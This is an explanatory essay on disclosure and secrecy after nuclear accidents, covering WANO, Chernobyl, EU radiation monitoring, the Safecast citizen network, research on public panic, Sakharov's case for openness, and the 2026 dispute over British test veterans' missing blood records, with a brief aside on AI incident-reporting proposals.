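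WANO keeps its inspection reports confidential, on the argument that engineers will admit more to colleagues than to a newspaper or a regulator who might fine them. This is very plausible, but outsiders cannot easily test it, because they would need the reports to find out whether the inspectors had been frank and whether the managers had acted. TEPCO was a member before 2011, so membership did not ensure that a plant was ready for a tsunami.

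American aviation has a better arrangement in this respect. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database.

This suggests that useful confidentiality differs from harmful secrecy in whether the information reaches everyone who could act on it. After the fuel channel burst at Leningrad in 1975, Soviet officials gave other RBMK plants a false or very incomplete cause. Leaving the Leningrad operators' names out of the report would have done no harm, but hiding how the reactor behaved left the staff at Chernobyl without a warning. Confidential exchange among operators meets this test for faults that operators can fix, but not when the operators are the problem or when the people who need to act live outside the plant.

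Some recent proposals for reporting AI incidents borrow from nuclear rules. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems*, proposes a legal duty to report and justifies each part by citing American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treat enforcement and the anonymity of reporters as separate choices. The nuclear comparison is weakest on what should trigger a report. A regulator can define a reportable nuclear event by a dose or a failed valve, but many harms from AI leave no physical sign like these, and people may disagree about whether the system caused them. Foreign laboratories can also detect a nuclear release from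 traces on air filters, but they cannot detect an AI incident this way.

### Who else has a detector

European countries depend less on one another's announcements than they did in 1986. Under a 1987 decision, a member state must inform the European Commission when it takes widespread measures to protect its public after an accident or after detecting abnormal radioactivity. About 5,000 automatic stations in nearly 40 countries also send their readings to a shared system that anyone can view online.

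These stations measure gamma radiation, so they respond quickly to a large release but miss a small one. The ruthenium cloud of 2017 would have raised normal background radiation by far less than a thousandth even at Zimnicea, where its concentration in the air was highest. Laboratories found it only because they also drew air through filters and analysed the dust. Each country still runs its own stations and can shut them down, as apparently happened in Russia after Nyonoksa.

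Automatic readings can also be wrong or impossible to explain. When Russian troops entered the Chernobyl exclusion zone in February 2022, several monitors there suddenly showed much higher radiation. In *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*, Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) calculated that contaminated dust stirred up by tanks, which many people had assumed was the cause, could not account for the increase. Because the zone was occupied, nobody independent could check the readings with a second instrument.

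Volunteers can sometimes supply independent radiation measurements. Safecast, a citizen network that started in Japan in March 2011, designed a Geiger counter with a GPS receiver that people could fix to a car. The network publishes all its readings for anyone to use. At a normal background of 0.1 microsieverts an hour, the detector registers about 35 counts a minute. It would register only about three in five seconds, so chance alone could easily halve or double the result. Over a full minute, the typical error falls to about 17 per cent, and averaging readings from many cars at the same spot reduces it further.

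Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues (2017) compared the volunteers' data with the American aerial survey of Fukushima in *Validating Safecast data by comparisons to a U.S. Department of Energy Fukushima Prefecture aerial survey*. The two sets agreed closely on which places had more radiation, but the American figures were generally higher. Some of the difference could reflect a real drop in radiation, since rain washes caesium off roads and the volunteers took many of their readings later. The volunteers' map is therefore a good guide to which districts have more radiation, but is less reliable for exact levels.

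Safecast could not have replaced the missing official data in the first weeks. Its cars began mapping in April 2011, after most of the iodine-131 had decayed. A Geiger counter also cannot distinguish iodine from caesium or measure what is in a child's thyroid. Safecast has been most useful for the less urgent task of checking whether the government's maps of contaminated land are reliable. Residents who doubt an official reading can borrow a detector and take their own measurement.

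### Does a warning cause panic?

Officials have repeatedly cited fear of panic as a reason for silence, and sociologists have studied whether that fear is justified. Enrico Quarantelli began interviewing survivors of American disasters in the late 1940s and found that people rarely fled wildly or trampled others. They usually looked for relatives, asked neighbours what was happening and left in fairly good order. Later research on fires and bombings has mostly found the same. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argued that people in authority often fear public panic without evidence and sometimes make a disaster worse by acting on that fear.

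Most of this research concerns dangers that people can see. Radiation is invisible, and there is good evidence that people go to great trouble to protect themselves from it. At Three Mile Island, the governor's advice to leave covered only a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. In 1987, scrap dealers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned caesium source from a clinic, and about 112,000 people came to be checked. The checks found 249 people who were contaminated, but they also took up a great deal of scarce specialists' time.

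Fear can do worse harm than this. *The victims of Chernobyl in Greece* (Trichopoulos et al., 1987) estimated from a fall in births that women in Greece ended about 2,500 wanted pregnancies after the accident, although the radiation there was far too low to justify it. Many obstetricians at first thought abortion prudent or gave in to frightened patients. At Fukushima, about 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after a hurried evacuation. Public panic did not cause these deaths, because officials had ordered the evacuation, but the deaths show that moving people can be more dangerous than a modest dose of radiation.

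These are the best reasons to be careful with warnings, but they are weaker reasons to withhold them. The Greek women needed a doctor who could tell them that their dose was tiny, and the evacuated patients needed ambulances and a plan. People near Three Mile Island left after three days of contradictory statements, so their departure is poor evidence of what a clear warning would have done. No experiment has compared a town kept informed with one kept uninformed, but the known harms seem to come more from confusion and bad planning than from accurate information.

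A better argument for waiting is that early numbers are often wrong. The NRC's calculation on the Friday at Three Mile Island led to an unnecessary recommendation to evacuate, and Japan's forecast of 15 March 2011 assumed a release far larger than the real one. The Meteorological Society of Japan used the same argument when it asked its members to be careful with their forecasts. But wrong numbers also spread when officials withhold information. A few days after Chernobyl, while Soviet officials were reporting two deaths, an American news agency reported that 2,000 people might have died. Officials can often publish a range and say what would change it, so readers can revise the figure later without concluding that someone lied.

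Weapons secrecy is harder to dismiss as a reason for withholding information, because detailed measurements can reveal secrets. The British Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear emergency planning and atmospheric testing programme* explains that the ministry has to consider the sensitivity of its operations and what an accident would mean for defence policy, as well as public safety. American scientists learned from the missing caesium in the Urals that the Soviet plant had separated it from its waste, and a few nanograms of ruthenium in Vienna showed what kind of reactor the fuel had come from.

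The readings people need for protection are usually less revealing than the ones an intelligence service wants. A farmer needs to know whether the milk is over the limit, and a total for iodine-131 is enough for that. The exact mix of plutonium isotopes could stay secret for years without putting the farmer at risk. A foreign intelligence service may also be able to collect its own samples, which the farmer usually cannot do. A government with a weapons secret to protect therefore has a case for withholding some of the measurements, but a much weaker case for withholding all of them.

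### Sakharov's case for openness

Andrei Sakharov had worked under this secrecy while helping design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In 1958 he published an estimate of the long-term harm from carbon-14 that bomb tests release into the air. By the time of Chernobyl, he had been arguing for years that scientific secrecy and political control of information were dangerous in themselves. He did not want to abandon nuclear power. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, he told people worried about nuclear power to concentrate on "demands to assure its complete safety", and he proposed putting reactors underground.

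According to the foundation, the organisations that designed the RBMK also worked on nuclear weapons, and they applied the same secrecy rules to power stations. Soviet officials even classified technical information about Three Mile Island. The Americans had already published their findings, so the restriction can only have kept the lessons from Soviet readers, including engineers who ran reactors.

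The foundation admires Sakharov and says his concerns became central to nuclear governance after Chernobyl. He could have had little direct influence on the Convention, since he was still in internal exile when governments adopted it. His argument also needs qualifying, because giving the right specialists the facts is not always enough. The RBMK's designers knew about the control rod flaw by the end of 1983 and still did not fix it. Openness might have helped there in a different way, by allowing people without a career at stake to ask why nothing had changed.

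### Britain's test veterans and the missing blood counts

Sakharov's argument concerns information that could prevent the next accident. Records that a government opens after seventy years can no longer do that, but people may still need them to prove a claim or learn why they fell ill. In 2026 access to such records became a political issue in Britain over the men who took part in its nuclear weapons tests. The explosions were deliberate, so the dispute is weak evidence of how a government behaves after an accident, but it involves some of the same institutions. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Authority ran both Windscale and the laboratory that built the bombs.

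About 22,000 British personnel took part in nuclear weapons tests between 1952 and 1967. Many believe that radiation damaged their health, and they have spent decades asking for the results of blood and urine tests. In 2018 defence minister Tobias Ellwood told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence could find no information about blood testing. After the Daily Mirror published evidence of blood tests in 2022, the ministry agreed to a review. It released the findings in July 2026.

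The *Nuclear Test Veterans Records Exercise Phase 1 Report* by AWE, the successor to the bomb laboratory, acknowledges "extensive blood and some urine testing". The Mirror's report of 16 July, which the website nuclear-news.net reposted, misrepresented this. *Ministry of Defence (MoD) finally admits ‘extensive’ human radiation experiments* (Boniface, 2026) said the ministry had admitted to an extensive programme of experiments on troops. AWE had used "extensive" to describe testing, mostly blood counts to check whether men were fit to go. It found very few references to tests after exposure, which an experiment on the effects of radiation would have needed.

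The missing blood counts would also reveal less than many veterans hope. AWE explains that a blood count changes noticeably only after a very high dose. The laboratory relied on film badges, which darken with radiation, and it kept those records. But a badge does not measure the dust a man has breathed in. Urine tests can detect it, but AWE found that doctors used them only occasionally. At the first bomb test, in 1952, urine samples from men who had walked on contaminated ground without respirators contained radioactivity, though below the limits of the time. Most participants seem never to have had their urine tested, so no archive would hold results for them.

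The Army Historical Branch's *Blood and Urine Monitoring Arrangements for British Army Participants in Nuclear Tests* estimates how many blood counts had gone missing by scaling up from the records of 350 of about 7,000 soldiers.

| Soldiers who should have had a blood count | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Blood count found | 1,012 |
| Not found, probably because the file went to the pensions office and never came back | 484 |
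| Never tested, because they sailed before the order | 230 |
| Not found, no specific explanation | about 640 |

The estimates are less exact than they look, because each man in the sample stands for twenty. The figure of 1,012 is therefore based on about 50 actual files, and if the sample was random, the true number could easily be anywhere from 750 to 1,270. The rules did not require a count for a further 4,638 soldiers, most of them at the Christmas Island tests.

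The pension files are the most troubling case because they harmed the veterans who were asking for help. When a veteran claimed that the tests had made him ill, his claim set off a process that removed the medical evidence from his own record. This appears to have been a failure to return papers rather than a plan.

*Inside the MOD's Nuclear Test Records Disaster*, by the veterans' campaign group LABRATS, says that the records of all 1,353 soldiers without a blood count are missing. This is overstated, because some of the men never had the test. The group's account of the other services is more damaging. Of 270 navy files, 20 contained a blood count. At least 47 navy records in the sample had been destroyed, ten of them in 2025, during the review. The air force lost six files in 2023 because a database listed men with no recorded birth date as born in 1800 or 1900, which made their papers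 appear old enough to destroy. In November 2025 the ministry's top official stopped all destruction of service and medical records.

LABRATS also quotes a 1958 letter in which Roy Pilgrim of the bomb laboratory argued for testing everyone's blood. "Our main concern is to avoid subsequent claims and legal battles", he wrote. The letter shows that officials were thinking about lawsuits from the start. Senior air force doctors opposed Pilgrim. The Air Historical Branch's *The Nuclear Test Veteran Record Discovery Exercise* quotes their view that blood counts under service conditions were "scientifically worthless" and that doing them would be "immoral". Their opposition explains, without a cover-up, why many airmen have no blood count.

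### "No evidence of deliberate concealment"

The ministry says its review found no evidence of deliberate concealment. The strength of that finding depends on how thoroughly the reviewers searched. Three people did the air force's part alongside their other work. On 1 September 2025 they received permission to open medical records, and they had two months to retrieve and study them. The army's historians advised readers to use their report with some caution until someone had written a full account for all the services. They also began their conclusions by saying that interest in the blood tests had come from veterans' health concerns and had led to a "litigation strategy" by LABRATS. This is an odd way for a neutral inquiry to introduce the people who had asked for it.

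The reviewers also left a large collection of files largely unsearched. In December 2025, an MP asked the ministry to extend the review to its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The minister, Sandher-Jones (2025), replied in *Veterans* that there were no plans to change the review's scope. The reviewers then came across up to 50,000 paper files on radiation exposure in a Derbyshire warehouse, apparently collected by the same laboratory. A brief look found at least one test veteran's medical records among them. Boniface (2026), in *Nuclear test veterans’ medical records were gathered by secret government lab*, a Mirror story of 4 August reposted by nuclear-news.net, reports that ministers had not said whether or when anyone would search the rest.

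The ministry told the Mirror that finding more material did not change the review's conclusion. This is true in the narrow sense that unread files are not evidence. But while 50,000 relevant files remain unopened, the search provides little evidence about whether somebody hid them. The files may turn out to be routine exposure records for dockyard workers and radiographers, with only a few test veterans among them.

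Ellwood now believes there was a cover-up. In a BBC report of 2 September, *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans’ records, ex-minister claims*, Wilson (2026) quotes him accusing officials of having "deliberately withheld" information and wanting to delay its release until the survivors had died. He is a good witness to what officials told him in 2018, but he offers no document to support his claim about their motive. The review's evidence of scattered files and careless destruction would also explain why officials told him they had found nothing.

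The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) says that it built a database called Merlin between 2006 and 2008 so that the Ministry of Defence and its lawyers could quickly find evidence for a court case. Merlin holds more than 28,000 records on the tests, according to a May 2024 statement to the UK Parliament. The minister published 151 of them that day, after searches for the words "blood" and "urine". Sandher-Jones (2026) told an MP in *Veterans* that more than 19,300 were open at the National Archives by April 2026. For about sixteen years, government lawyers could search a collection that most veterans could not. The ministry has also withdrawn some weapons files from public access while it reassesses them, according to its *Review of nuclear archive records*.

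On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an independent panel under Bishop James Jones, who had led a similar one on the Hillsborough football disaster. The Prime Minister's Office's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long* (2026) describes it as a non-statutory inquiry, which cannot compel witnesses or documents. A bill before Parliament would give officials a legal duty of candour towards the panel, and Burnham expects them to act as if the duty already applied. ABC News' *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the panel will publish interim findings by October 2027.

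Burnham may have made a panel's work harder by telling the Commons the next day that it was "a fact" that the veterans had suffered cancers and other illnesses at far above the expected rate, and that the damage had passed to their descendants (Burnham (2026), in *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans*). The latest official study, by Gillies and Haylock in 2022, found that participants had died at a rate only about 2 per cent higher than similar servicemen who had not taken part, with a clearer excess of some leukaemias. Veterans distrust these studies, and the Mirror reports that they left out more than 5,000 participants. A panel could examine that complaint, but it would need to be free to conclude that the prime minister was wrong.

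The day before the announcement, Forces News spoke to Colin Duncan, who had wiped radioactive dust off aircraft with a cloth and later developed lymphoma. *They knew the harm back then* (King, 2026) reports that Duncan feared the investigation would not go far enough, because he thought the problem was the ministry rather than the ministers. Burnham hopes to agree the panel's members by the end of the year and its terms of reference by January. The Mirror reported in August that even staff at AWE, which is responsible for the files in Derbyshire, need individual permission from another part of the ministry to search them.
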